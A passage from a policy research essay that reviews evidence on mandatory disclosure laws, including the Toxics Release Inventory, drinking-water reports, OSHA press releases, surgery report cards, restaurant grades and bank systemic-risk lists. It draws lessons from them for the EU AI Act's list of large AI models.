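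Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, tested the rival explanation on oil refineries, which are few in number, use a stable technology and cannot easily switch to unlisted chemicals. She linked their TRI reports to confidential census data on inputs, output and spending on pollution control. The refineries became much cleaner after 1987 without changing their inputs or products. But their toxic air releases rose and fell with their emissions of ordinary regulated pollutants such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides. Refineries that spent more on controlling those pollutants also released fewer toxics, as did refineries in states that set targets for reducing toxics.

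Bui concludes that the benefits of publicity had been overstated and those of conventional regulation underestimated. She thinks the register most probably worked through state and local governments, which used the data to write stricter rules. Refineries are unusually heavily regulated, so publicity may have mattered more in other industries. Still, it will be just as hard to separate the effect of the EU's list from the effect of the legal duties that come with it.

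Releases have not fallen every year since the early declines. Borst (2025), in *EPA*, wrote that American plants reported 3.35 billion pounds of releases for 2023, 2% more than in 2022 but 21% less than a decade before. The same day, the EPA published its own account, headlined *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025).

### Did shareholders punish the polluters?

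Publicity should change a company's behaviour only if someone penalises the company for a bad figure. Several economists used event studies to look for that penalty in share prices. An event study uses a share's usual relationship with the market to estimate how its price would have moved on a given day without the news. Researchers treat the difference between the actual and estimated movements, called the abnormal return, as the effect of the news.

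Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied the first publication of the data, in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures. Companies that had reported to the TRI lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day of publication. Over six days the average loss was 1.2%, according to *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, which puts losses in the month after the Bhopal disaster at around 30%.

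Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the release data were published later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Supporters of disclosure most want to see this link between financial loss and clean-up.

There are at least two other possible explanations. Investors reacted most to companies whose figures were unexpectedly high, and those companies had the most to cut. Their next figures would also tend to be lower even if nothing changed at the plant, because exceptionally high figures are often partly due to error. Bui and Mayer found a similar pattern in Massachusetts, where each pound an area reported in 1987 was associated with a fall of about three quarters of a pound by 1992, and little else about the area helped predict the change.

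Cohen later wrote that the TRI led companies to improve, but that nobody fully understands how. The share prices may have fallen only because investors expected fines and clean-up bills, not because the companies' reputations were damaged. He therefore cautions against assuming that another disclosure programme would have the same effect.

Bui raised a statistical objection to the event studies as a group. EPA publishes every company's data on the same day, so the companies' share movements that day are not independent evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 companies' shares each move at random by about 2% a day. If they move independently, chance shifts their average by only about 0.1%, and an average fall of 0.3% looks like strong evidence. If each pair of shares has even a weak correlation of 0.05, chance shifts the average by about 0.46% (2% × √(1/400 + 0.05 × (1 − 1/400))),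 and the same 0.3% fall could easily be luck. When Bui corrected for this among oil companies, the losses around publication dates were no longer statistically significant, and the reporting companies' returns looked much like those of oil companies that had nothing to report. Her sample was small enough to miss a modest effect, so her results cast doubt on the earlier findings but don't show that investors ignored the data.

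Later work suggests that investors' reaction depends on the industry. According to *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance*, investors rewarded electric utilities for lower emissions but did not penalise them for higher ones. They penalised chemical companies for higher emissions but did not reward them for lower ones, and they did not react to emissions in pulp and paper.

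Investor pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel followed thousands of plants after EPA enlarged the list of chemicals in the 1990s. Privately owned plants improved faster than those of listed companies, even though they had no publicly traded shares for investors to sell. Small plants and those near their company's headquarters also improved faster. Large companies reduced their total emissions but not the most harmful ones, which makes sense because the register totals releases by weight.

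### Waste that left by another gate

Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998), in *Toxics Release Information*, studied what chemical companies did after losing value on the stock market. They looked at repeated publications of the data because they expected investors to react more once they could compare a company with its own past and with its rivals. Companies did lose value in 1990–94, and afterwards they released less on their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere. The effect on total toxic waste was negligible.

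The Massachusetts figures in the EPA volume, which cover industries and chemicals subject to reporting from the start, show something similar for a whole state. Between 1991 and 1998, on-site releases fell by 68%, from 17.6 to 5.6 million pounds. The amount that plants sent off-site, calculated by subtracting on-site releases from the combined totals, rose by 7% over the same years and then fell by almost half in 1999.

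Moving waste off-site can be an improvement, for example when a specialist recycles a solvent that the plant would have let evaporate. But the same waste may also end up in someone else's landfill. Anyone who judged these plants by their on-site releases would have seen a large improvement in both cases.

Plants can also lower their reported releases by replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one. Cohen points out that a company at the top of the list could sell off the dirtiest part of its production and buy the output back from the new owner. He also gives the example of a company that emits a lot of an ozone-depleting gas and a little of a known carcinogen. If a new disclosure rule covers only carcinogens, the company may postpone its work on the ozone problem to deal with the smaller problem that the public can see.

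### Neighbours and house prices

If residents cared about the figures, homes near the worst plants should have lost value when the data came out, and gained value as releases fell. Bui and Mayer tested this in Massachusetts with house price indexes for 247 ZIP codes. The firm Case, Shiller and Weiss calculated the indexes from homes that sold more than once, so a change in the kind of house on the market could not distort them. Bui and Mayer compared each area with itself over time, which matters because areas with factories tend to have cheaper housing for many other reasons.

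Neither the first publication of the release data nor the later reductions in releases had a detectable effect on house prices. The estimates ruled out, with 95% confidence, that even an unusually large cut in releases raised prices by more than 0.5%. The result was the same in areas where many people read newspapers. Releases also fell no faster where residents were better educated or more likely to vote, which suggests that local campaigns did not force the plants to act.

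Bui and Mayer also note that, perversely, a plant that hopes to expand may welcome a fall in nearby land prices.

Two later studies, which could better isolate the response to new information, did find that house prices fell. In 1998 EPA began to require power plants and several other heavily polluting industries to report, and it published their first figures in 2000. The plants were already there and did not start polluting more in 2000, so any sudden change in prices would be a response to the information. Sanders (2012) found that median house prices fell by 2–3% in the affected areas, which covered more than 1,000 postal codes. Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018) used records of individual sales to compare prices just before and just after publication, and found an immediate drop near the newly reporting plants.

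The two sets of results may not conflict. Bui and Mayer averaged over whole postal areas, which could hide a fall in house prices on the streets nearest a plant. The first TRI data were also known to be poor and mostly reached people through the press, whereas by 2000 a home buyer could look up a plant online. Both later papers open with a remark by John Sheehan, an environmental campaigner, that everyone knew the plants polluted but the amount was news. That would explain why the figures affected prices even near plants that people could already see.

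Falling house prices show that people used the information, but not that they got plants to change what they did. The best evidence that local pressure had an effect comes from Kraft, Abel and Stephan, also in the EPA volume, who compared the records of 11,353 plants by state between 1991 and 1997. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had a higher ratio of plants cutting their releases to plants increasing them. But this is a correlation across 40 states, and states with more conservation group members probably differ in many other ways, including how strictly they enforce environmental law.

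### Dropping below the line

The most exact evidence of avoidance comes from Massachusetts, which in 1989 passed a law with stricter reporting rules than the federal ones. Once a plant exceeds the federal threshold for one chemical, it must report every listed chemical it uses in amounts over 10,000 pounds, including how much it uses and how much it releases. When a plant stops reporting a chemical, it can give the reason on the form.

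Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 2,000 of them. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,900. Its releases have fallen by 5%, but because it now uses too little solvent to have to report, the public record shows a fall of 100%.

Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, used these records to estimate how much of the state's apparent progress came from plants dropping below the reporting threshold. According to the working-paper version in the EPA volume, there were 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a plant reported a chemical one year and not the next. Plants answered the optional question in 1,271 of these cases, and in 844 of those, about two thirds, they said they were still using the chemical but in amounts below the threshold. They said they had eliminated it without a substitute in only 60. The closer a plant had been to the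 10,000-pound threshold, the more likely it was to have stopped reporting because its use fell below it.

Bennear could not observe what these plants released after they stopped reporting, so she calculated upper and lower limits on the decline. If they released nothing, as anyone who adds up the public data implicitly assumes, on-site releases in Massachusetts fell by 76% between 1990 and 1999. If each plant went on releasing its last reported amount each year, the decline was 43%. If the missing plants cut their releases at the same rate as those still reporting, it was 68%.

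Up to about 40% of the recorded improvement may have been an effect of the threshold. This worst case relies on guessing the reasons of the many plants that left the question blank. If we count only the plants that admitted to dropping below the threshold, the upper limit is 15–17%. Massachusetts is also not typical. Its plants released far less on average than those elsewhere, and the state ran a strong programme to reduce chemical use, so more of them may have been close enough to the threshold to drop below it. Some of the plants that did so surely used less of the chemicals, which was the aim of the law.

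Missing releases distorted plants' rankings more than they distorted trends. Bennear sorted plants into four groups by their reported releases, then sorted them again with the missing releases added. In the worst case, 45% of plants changed group. Of the plants that had looked cleanest, 66% belonged in a worse group, while only 24% of those that had looked dirtiest belonged in a better one. On the strictest count, these figures were 33% and 7%. A place among the worst polluters was therefore fairly reliable, but a good score often meant only that a plant had stopped filing forms. A model's absence from an official list of dangerous AI models would deserve similar suspicion.

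Before 2001, the federal reporting threshold for lead excluded most of the plants that used it but only a modest share of the lead. That year EPA lowered the threshold to 100 pounds, and the number of plants reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444. The reported total rose by 19%, to 443 million pounds, and about half of the increase came from plants that had not reported lead the year before.

### Checking the reports against the air

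A plant that stayed on the register could report lower releases without changing anything at the plant, by estimating leaks differently or counting a waste stream under another heading. Critics called these "phantom reductions". US government auditors were already questioning the register's accuracy in 1991.

In 2006 researchers compared the air releases in the TRI with readings from EPA's own monitors. The monitors did not always show a similar drop when plants reported a large one. The researchers also tested the reports against Benford's law, which says that in many natural sets of figures about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test cannot distinguish lies from rough guesses, because rounded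 estimates will fail it too. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) applied the same kind of test and found that the lead figures had become more accurate, which it describes as a puzzle.

More recent measurements are less encouraging. ProPublica's *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels* reports that EPA required 20 industrial plants to install air monitors temporarily and had the results by 2023. The monitors at coke makers, chemical plants and other sites picked up far higher emissions than the companies had estimated. Twenty plants are too few to establish an error rate for the whole register, which covers more than 20,000, but EPA had conceded that the estimation methods were often unreliable. ProPublica also reports that the Trump administration has since halted rules that would have required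 more than 130 plants to install monitors.

### What the fall was made of

The decline in reported releases was therefore a mixture, and researchers have measured some parts of it much better than others.

| Part of the fall | Best evidence of its size | What an AI developer might do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Real reduction | At least 43% of on-site releases in Massachusetts in 1990–99, if the reports were accurate (Bennear) | Train a less capable model |
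| Displacement | Chemical companies' total waste hardly changed after share-price losses (Khanna and colleagues) | Get more capability from computation that the threshold does not count |
| Threshold avoidance | Up to 15–17% of the fall in Massachusetts, or about 40% in the worst case (Bennear) | Stop a training run just short of 10^25 FLOP |
| Misreporting | No national estimate; monitors at 20 plants showed far more than the companies had estimated (ProPublica) | Estimate training compute in its own favour |

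These parts overlap, so they do not add up to 100%. For example, a real reduction at one site may also count as displacement if the waste went to another. The Massachusetts figures are still strong evidence of some improvement. It is much less clear how much of it came from publicity, because the share-price studies are fragile and the refinery evidence points to ordinary regulation. Publishing the figures probably contributed something, likely with the help of regulators who used them, but it also gave companies a reason to lower the reported numbers without necessarily cutting pollution.

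### Where a factory differs from an AI developer

The third column of the table matches only loosely, especially in the first row. A toxic release is harmful in itself, and for the plant it is waste. A paint factory that captures its solvent fumes can still sell the same paint. Training compute is closer to the product itself, so an AI developer that cut it by 43% would be selling a weaker model. The TRI therefore shows how companies respond when they have to publish something they would also like to reduce.

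Buyers do not choose a brand of paint because its factory tops the list of toxic releases, and engineers do not apply for jobs there for that reason. The TRI therefore provides mixed evidence about the effects of shame and none about prestige, so it offers no precedent if the EU's list makes some developers proud to be on it.

Homeowners can use the factory reports to find out which plant is upwind and how many pounds it released. An entry on the EU's list gives no comparable location or quantity. If house prices changed because people learned how much a plant polluted, a list that only names models leaves out the most useful information.

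The register's evidence on avoiding thresholds applies better to AI. The Massachusetts plants that dropped below the reporting threshold were mostly near it already, and the same should hold for AI developers. A company whose flagship model took fifty times the threshold will not shrink it to avoid being listed. A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might well stop at 0.95 × 10^25, particularly since staying below the threshold would spare it legal duties as well as publicity. The evidence on self-reporting also applies, because the Commission depends on developers' own compute figures much as EPA depends on plants' own estimates.

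Developers also have a better argument for secrecy than most factories do, although factories have one too. A company official told Cohen that he had tried to reconstruct his own firm's production process from public emissions and permit data, and had come within a few percentage points.

Massachusetts could measure avoidance only because it also collected the amount of each chemical in use and asked plants that stopped reporting why they had stopped. The EU could do the same with AI models. If the Commission collected compute figures for every model above 10^23 FLOP, the line for general-purpose models, then the Commission, at least, could see any cluster just below 10^25.

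## Better-identified studies of other disclosure laws

American manufacturers all had to start reporting their toxic releases in the same year, so economists could not compare them with similar factories that did not have to report. Other disclosure laws covered only some organisations, so researchers could compare the organisations that were covered with those that were not. A study that uses a rule change or cut-off in this way, without random assignment, is called a quasi-experiment.

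The usual method is difference-in-differences, and a study of drinking water is a simple example. Under a 1996 law, US water utilities serving more than 500 people must publish a yearly report listing their violations of health standards. Smaller ones need only supply it on request. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) matched each larger utility with a similar small one. After the first reporting year, 1998, the larger utilities had on average 0.023 fewer health violations a year than before, and the small ones had 0.016 more. If the larger utilities would otherwise have followed the same upward trend, the rule prevented an average of 0.039 violations per larger utility each year.

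Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a wet year, cancels out. The estimate will be wrong if something else affects only one group around the time the law takes effect. Researchers therefore repeat the analysis with false start dates, which should show no effect. Baker and colleagues tried four such dates and found no effect.

### Violations the regulator already knew about

The utilities had been reporting their violations to the authorities for years before 1998. The new rule changed who else heard about them.

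Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Systems serving at least 10,000 people had to mail their customers a water-quality report, and they cut their violations by 30–44%. Severe health violations fell by 40–57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project, which reviews disclosure laws.

Baker and colleagues then looked at 46,900 systems across the country from 1990 to 2001. Utilities that had to publish a report averaged 0.119 health violations a year. The requirement prevented 0.039 violations per utility each year, a fall of about 33%, or roughly one violation a year for every 26 utilities. The effect appeared immediately and lasted until the data ended.

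The national figure is less reliable than the Massachusetts one in some respects. When Baker and colleagues excluded the 4,147 systems serving 10,000 people or more and controlled closely for size, they no longer found an effect, so large utilities may account for most of it. Mailing the report had little or no effect beyond that of publishing it, depending on the statistical model. The federal data are also incomplete, since government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations.

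It is not clear why the utilities responded. Nearly all of them are local monopolies, half are publicly owned, and people drink only a small fraction of the water they buy, so a switch to bottled water would hardly reduce sales. Political pressure should have been stronger in richer or better-educated places, but Baker and colleagues found no consistent difference by income, race, education or voting. They think the most likely explanation is that managers who had to report their failures every year fixed the processes that caused them. They could not observe those processes, so this is a guess based on ruling out other explanations.

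A disclosure rule for mines separates the effect of publicity from that of information even more cleanly. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, to include their mine-safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public elsewhere. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with mines whose owners were not registered, before and after the rule.

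In a conference version of the study, Christensen and colleagues estimated that safety citations and injuries each fell by about 11%. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, summarises a working paper on 151 registered mine owners, in which citations per inspection hour fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity seems to have fallen too, which suggests that the companies gave up some output to improve safety and did not only improve their paperwork.

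Investors noticed the records. According to *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems*, an earlier version of the research, a company lost 0.39% of its value on average, or $39 million for a company worth $10 billion, when it disclosed an "imminent danger" order, which an inspector issues after finding a hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment.

Registered companies differ from private ones in many ways, and other pressures could have affected them in the same years. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a list of AI models would change nothing because everyone already knows the names. Putting a known fact where investors or managers have to look at it can have an effect. However, the facts in these cases were safety failures, and a mine owner could improve its record by repairing the mine.

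### A press release about somebody else's factory

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces US workplace safety law. Together with its state counterparts, it inspects less than 1% of workplaces a year, so it depends heavily on deterring violations at the rest. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in others. The press releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade magazines. OSHA's director, David Michaels, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

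Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared workplaces with fines just above and just below the cut-off. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but OSHA was far more likely to publicise the larger fine. This design, known as regression discontinuity, fails if employers can negotiate their fines down to just below the cut-off. OSHA had told only its own staff about the cut-off, and Johnson found no pile-up of fines on either side of it.

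To see how other employers reacted, Johnson looked at later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within 5 km of the fined one. In the 2017 draft, these neighbours had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection where the original fine was just above the cut-off than where it was just below. But regional offices followed the rule loosely, and crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection for each press release issued, a 73% fall from the 2.36 that the neighbours otherwise averaged.

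The division also magnifies any error in the 0.45 almost fourfold, so the finding that violations fell is more reliable than the exact percentage. That finding holds up well, since the effect vanished when Johnson moved the cut-off to other, meaningless amounts. Workplaces in other sectors did not react at any distance, while same-sector workplaces reacted up to 50 km away, according to Johnson's 2022 slides.

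There were also fewer serious accidents. Over three years, the neighbours of workplaces fined just above the cut-off had 0.13 fewer inspections triggered by a death or by an accident that hospitalised at least three workers, a drop of 47%. Such accidents are rare, so this estimate is less precise.

An ordinary OSHA inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 28–48%, according to earlier research that Johnson cites. *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, reports that one press release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections. The 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 km, so the comparison depends heavily on the distance over which the effect is counted.

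Johnson also tested whether employers had become more afraid of inspectors. If so, they should have improved most on the kinds of violation described in the press release, but they improved at least as much on others. Employers improved where labour unions were strong but not where they were weak. According to the 2022 slides, the effect was also larger in places with healthy local newspapers. Workers apparently used the news to demand safer conditions, and employers made improvements early to avoid disputes.

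Something similar could happen in AI, since skilled researchers are scarce and can change employers more easily than most factory workers can. But the employers in Johnson's study could stay out of the newspaper by obeying the law. A small developer that sees a rival on the EU's list learns only that big models get listed, and that it can stay off the list by keeping its own model small. A Commission announcement of a fine or recall order under the AI Act that explained what the company had done wrong would be much closer to an OSHA press release than an entry on the Article 52(6) list is.

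### Surgeons and their sickest patients

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, both raw and adjusted for how ill the patients were. From 1992 it published rates for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania did the same that November. Death rates in New York fell, and several studies attributed the decline to these report cards.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, thought those studies had looked at the wrong patients. Surgeons choose whom to operate on, so the death rate among surgical patients can fall because surgery got better or because surgeons turned away the people most likely to die. Surgeons don't choose who is hospitalized with a heart attack, so Dranove and colleagues followed about 1.8 million elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had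 surgery, and compared New York and Pennsylvania with the other states.

In an example with invented numbers, a surgeon operates on 90 routine patients, of whom 2% die, and ten very ill patients, of whom 12% die, for a total of three deaths. The state's adjustment formula doesn't capture all of the very ill patients' risk and predicts that only 8% of them will die. It therefore predicts 2.6 deaths in total, which makes an average surgeon look 15% worse than average. If the surgeon refuses the ten very ill patients, the death rate among those operated on falls to 2%, as predicted. But if a quarter of those ten die without surgery, deaths among the original 100 patients rise from 3 to 4.3 while the published figure improves.

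The data fit this explanation. Dranove and colleagues measured how ill patients were by how much hospitals had spent on them, or how long they had stayed, in the previous year. By those measures, bypass patients in the two states became 4–5% healthier relative to patients elsewhere, but heart attack patients as a whole did not. In an earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

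Bypass operations increased, but only among healthier patients, who gained little from them. Sicker patients received fewer angioplasties, the main alternative, in which a doctor widens the artery with a small balloon. The share of sicker patients who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks and hospital spending also rose. In one version of the model, the one-year death rate rose by 0.8 percentage points, though other versions showed no clear change.

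When Dranove and colleagues applied the older method and looked only at patients who had surgery, they found, as earlier studies had, that deaths fell by about one percentage point. Whether the report cards appear to have succeeded or failed depends on whether the analysis includes the patients surgeons declined.

Teaching hospitals, which are probably better on average, did take on more of the most seriously ill patients, as supporters of report cards had hoped. The data cover only the first few years, and hospitals might have improved later. In a comparison with only three neighbouring states, the harm to sicker patients remained statistically significant, but the increase in spending did not.

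The EU's list has no scores, so it gives developers no reason to avoid hard cases. It would if the Commission also published safety results, such as the number of incidents or the outcome of tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer could then improve its figures by running easier tests or by refusing customers in risky fields such as medicine. Those customers would go to a less careful supplier or do without. Adjusting the figures for difficulty would be at least as hard as it was for heart patients, because the developer knows far more than the regulator about which tests a model is likely to fail.

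### The dispute over restaurant grades

For years the best-known success in this literature was a Los Angeles County programme, begun on 16 January 1998, that issued hygiene letter grades for restaurants to display. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, have since adopted grading, and officials and commentators cited the 20% figure in many of the local debates.

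Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, came across the problem while planning a randomised trial of grades in Seattle. They wanted to know why illness data were so much noisier than the Los Angeles result implied. They reproduced the original figures for 1995–99, then extended the hospital data to 1983–2009 and added decades of mandatory illness reports.

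The longer series showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history hit the south of the state just before Los Angeles introduced the grades. Health researchers traced it mainly to one large egg ranch. Illness then fell across southern California as egg producers adopted stricter safety rules. In neighbouring Orange County, which introduced no grades, the salmonella rate fell 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles.

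Ho and colleagues also ran the original statistical model on the other southern counties, as if they had introduced grades in 1998. For 1995–99, the estimated fall in hospital admissions was about 27% in Los Angeles and 24% in the other counties, which had made no such change. The difference-in-differences comparison with the whole state failed because northern California had never had the outbreak and so had no recovery from it.

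In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) accept that the decline in Los Angeles is clear compared with central and northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the rule's effects may have spilled over to neighbouring areas, for instance because restaurant chains improved all their branches. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answer that adding two earlier years of data removes the effect, and that spillovers would also undermine the original comparison.

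The timing supports the critics. Orange County's salmonella rate fell by 18% in 1996, two years before any restaurant in Los Angeles displayed a grade, so the fall cannot have been a spillover from the grades. The 20% figure should probably be dropped. The grades may still have had an effect, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, and there is separate evidence that diners respond to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting the scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco cut purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to others. A pop-up alert for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one alert were less likely to receive a second.

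Restaurants can also benefit from lenient inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project cites research that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

### When disclosure works

In an influential 2007 book, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that disclosure laws succeed only if users can fit the new information into decisions they already make, and the disclosing organisation then notices their choices and responds. A hygiene grade on a restaurant door works well because customers see it while deciding whether to go in, but a water quality report works badly because customers have no other supplier.

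Later studies cast doubt on both examples. The 2007 book relied on a fall in illness credited to the Los Angeles grades, but Ho and colleagues showed that the fall was about as large in nearby counties where grading had not changed. Fung and colleagues also expected the water reports to lose their effect over time, but Baker and colleagues found the effect stable for four years. The account still suggests useful questions about any disclosure regime, as long as one does not assume that disclosure works only through customers.

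| Disclosure regime | Who reads it? | Can they act on it? | Can the discloser improve its standing? | Can it game the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-quality reports | Customers, and the utility's own managers | Barely, since utilities are monopolies | Yes, by preventing violations | Partly, by sampling strategically |
| Mine records in financial reports | Investors | Yes, by selling shares | Yes, by removing hazards | Not easily, since inspectors write the citations |
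| OSHA press releases | Workers, local readers, other employers | Yes, where unions are strong | Yes, by obeying safety rules | Not easily, since inspectors set the fines |
| Surgery report cards | Patients and the doctors who refer them | Yes, by choosing another surgeon | Yes, by operating better | Easily, by refusing sick patients |
| Restaurant grades | Diners | Yes, on the spot | Yes, at the next inspection | Partly, if inspectors are lenient |
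| The EU's list of AI models | Journalists, business customers, investors, rivals | Only by asking the developer further questions | Not through safety work | Yes, by staying under 10^25 FLOP or undercounting compute |

How freely readers can act on the information predicts the results poorly. Water utilities improved even though their customers could do almost nothing, while the sickest patients ended up worse off even though patients could choose providers. The last two columns predict the results better. In the water, mining and OSHA cases, the published fact was a fault that the organisation could correct. Government inspectors did the measuring in mining and OSHA, the two cases where publicity seems to have worked most cleanly. Surgeons, by contrast, controlled which patients entered their own statistics, and many used that control.

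The EU's list does badly on both counts. It is the only regime in the table where those listed can't improve their standing by being safer. Developers also count their own training compute, and the law states the 10^25 threshold, whereas OSHA kept its cut-off secret. The list can therefore improve safety mainly through the questions its readers ask. A few large business customers or investors could ask them effectively, much as unions did for factory workers, but they would need other sources to judge the answers.

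The Commission could change the last row using information it already has. If it published its orders to reduce risks beside each name, as American mine owners must publish the orders they receive, developers could improve their entries by needing fewer orders. Publishing incident counts would be riskier, for the same reason as publishing bypass death rates. The developer that looked hardest for incidents would report the most, so the easiest way to get a clean record would be to stop looking for them.

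## What banks and online platforms did when officially named

The disclosure laws covered so far publicise something a company did, such as releasing a chemical or failing an inspection. Financial regulators and the European Commission also list companies that may have done nothing wrong but are so large that trouble at one could spread to everybody else. These lists most closely resemble the one in Article 52(6), because they name a small group of powerful companies as sources of system-wide risk and give them extra duties. The list of banks is fifteen years old and the list of online platforms is about three and a half.

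### How the bank list works

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, governments rescued other large banks to stop the panic from spreading. Lenders who expect such a rescue consider the bank "too big to fail". They worry less about losing their money, so they charge the bank less interest, and the bank has less reason to be careful.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, responded in November 2011 with a package of rules and a list of 29 banks. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) explains that the board chose the banks using a method from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. The FSB has updated the list every year since. According to the Swiss Finance Institute (2015), a listed bank faces closer supervision, must hold extra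 capital and falls under special arrangements for winding it up if it fails.

Capital here means money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. The extra amount depends on a score based on thirteen indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial institutions, services that others could not easily replace, complexity, and cross-border business. For each indicator, the Basel Committee divides the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks and expresses the result in hundredths of a percent. A bank that accounted for 2% of the total on every indicator would score 200.

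| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counting for more. When the Basel Committee created the scale, it left the top bucket empty to discourage the largest banks from growing into it. National supervisors can also use their own judgement to adjust a bank's position.

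The bank list therefore has two features that the AI list will lack. It grades its members, so a bank can reduce its burden without leaving the list, and its calculation is public. In November 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) published the totals used in the calculation and the figures for individual banks, so outsiders can recompute the scores.

### How investors took the news

Investors could see the list as bad news, because capital is expensive, or as good news, because it shows which banks governments consider too important to let fail. Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015), in *The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking*, tried to measure the two effects separately. They tracked the share prices of the 300 largest banks from 52 countries through 12 events, some about the new rules and others about the naming of banks. The new rules lowered the value of the banks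 they covered, and being officially named partly offset that loss.

The cost of a capital surcharge and the savings from lower interest rates can be of similar size, as an example with invented numbers shows. A bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a 1% surcharge must hold another €10 billion of capital. If shareholders expect a return five percentage points higher than lenders do, that costs the bank €500 million a year. Suppose the bank also owes €500 billion, and its lenders accept an interest rate 0.1 percentage points lower because they are now more confident of a rescue. The bank then saves €500 million a year, which cancels the cost of the surcharge.

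Bui's objection to the toxic-release studies applies here, since all the listed banks are named on the same day. The first list appeared on 4 November 2011, during the G20 summit in Cannes and in the same week that the Greek prime minister proposed and then dropped a referendum on the country's bailout, so bank shares had other reasons to move. An event study of that date alone detected no abnormal returns. Investors may already have guessed the names, since the Financial Times had printed a list of thirty institutions two years earlier.

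The European Union keeps a second list, of "other systemically important institutions", most of which matter mainly to one country. *On Becoming an O-SII ("Other Systemically Important Institution")* finds that the shares of the named banks fell when the European Banking Authority published the list. The reaction reversed within days, apparently because investors came to see the banks as too big to fail. The price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a bank's default, rose and then fell. A reversal within a few days is hard to distinguish from noise, but the fall in swap prices is what one would expect if lenders had become more confident of a rescue.

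US investors seem to have reacted less. In *An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail after the Dodd-Frank Act*, Cyree, Whitledge and Winters looked for the opposite effect, a fall in share prices as Congress tried to abolish rescues. They found very little reaction, including among the institutions that the law singled out. Either investors doubted that rescues were over or the guarantee had not been worth much.

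There are also some signs that being listed brings prestige. In 2025 the FSB moved the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China into the third bucket, meaning that its failure would do more damage than before and that it must hold more capital. *China's ICBC Gets Global Systematically Important Bank Upgrade* (Qi, 2025) presents the move as a promotion in its headline and notes that no Chinese bank had reached the tier before. One headline is weak evidence, but the press could plausibly do the same for a Chinese or European developer that joins OpenAI and Google on an EU list.

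Balance sheets show banks' behaviour more directly than share prices, which reflect investors' expectations. *The Impact of the Designation of G-SIBs* compared the balance sheets of banks designated as globally systemically important with those of other large banks and found that the designated banks slowed their asset growth after 2011, as regulators wanted. The slowdown was also a response to the capital charge, which makes each additional loan more expensive, so it is weak evidence of what naming alone would have done.

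### Smaller on the last day of the year

For most indicators, banks report the figure for the last day of their financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking for a few days in late December and growing back in January, a practice called window dressing.

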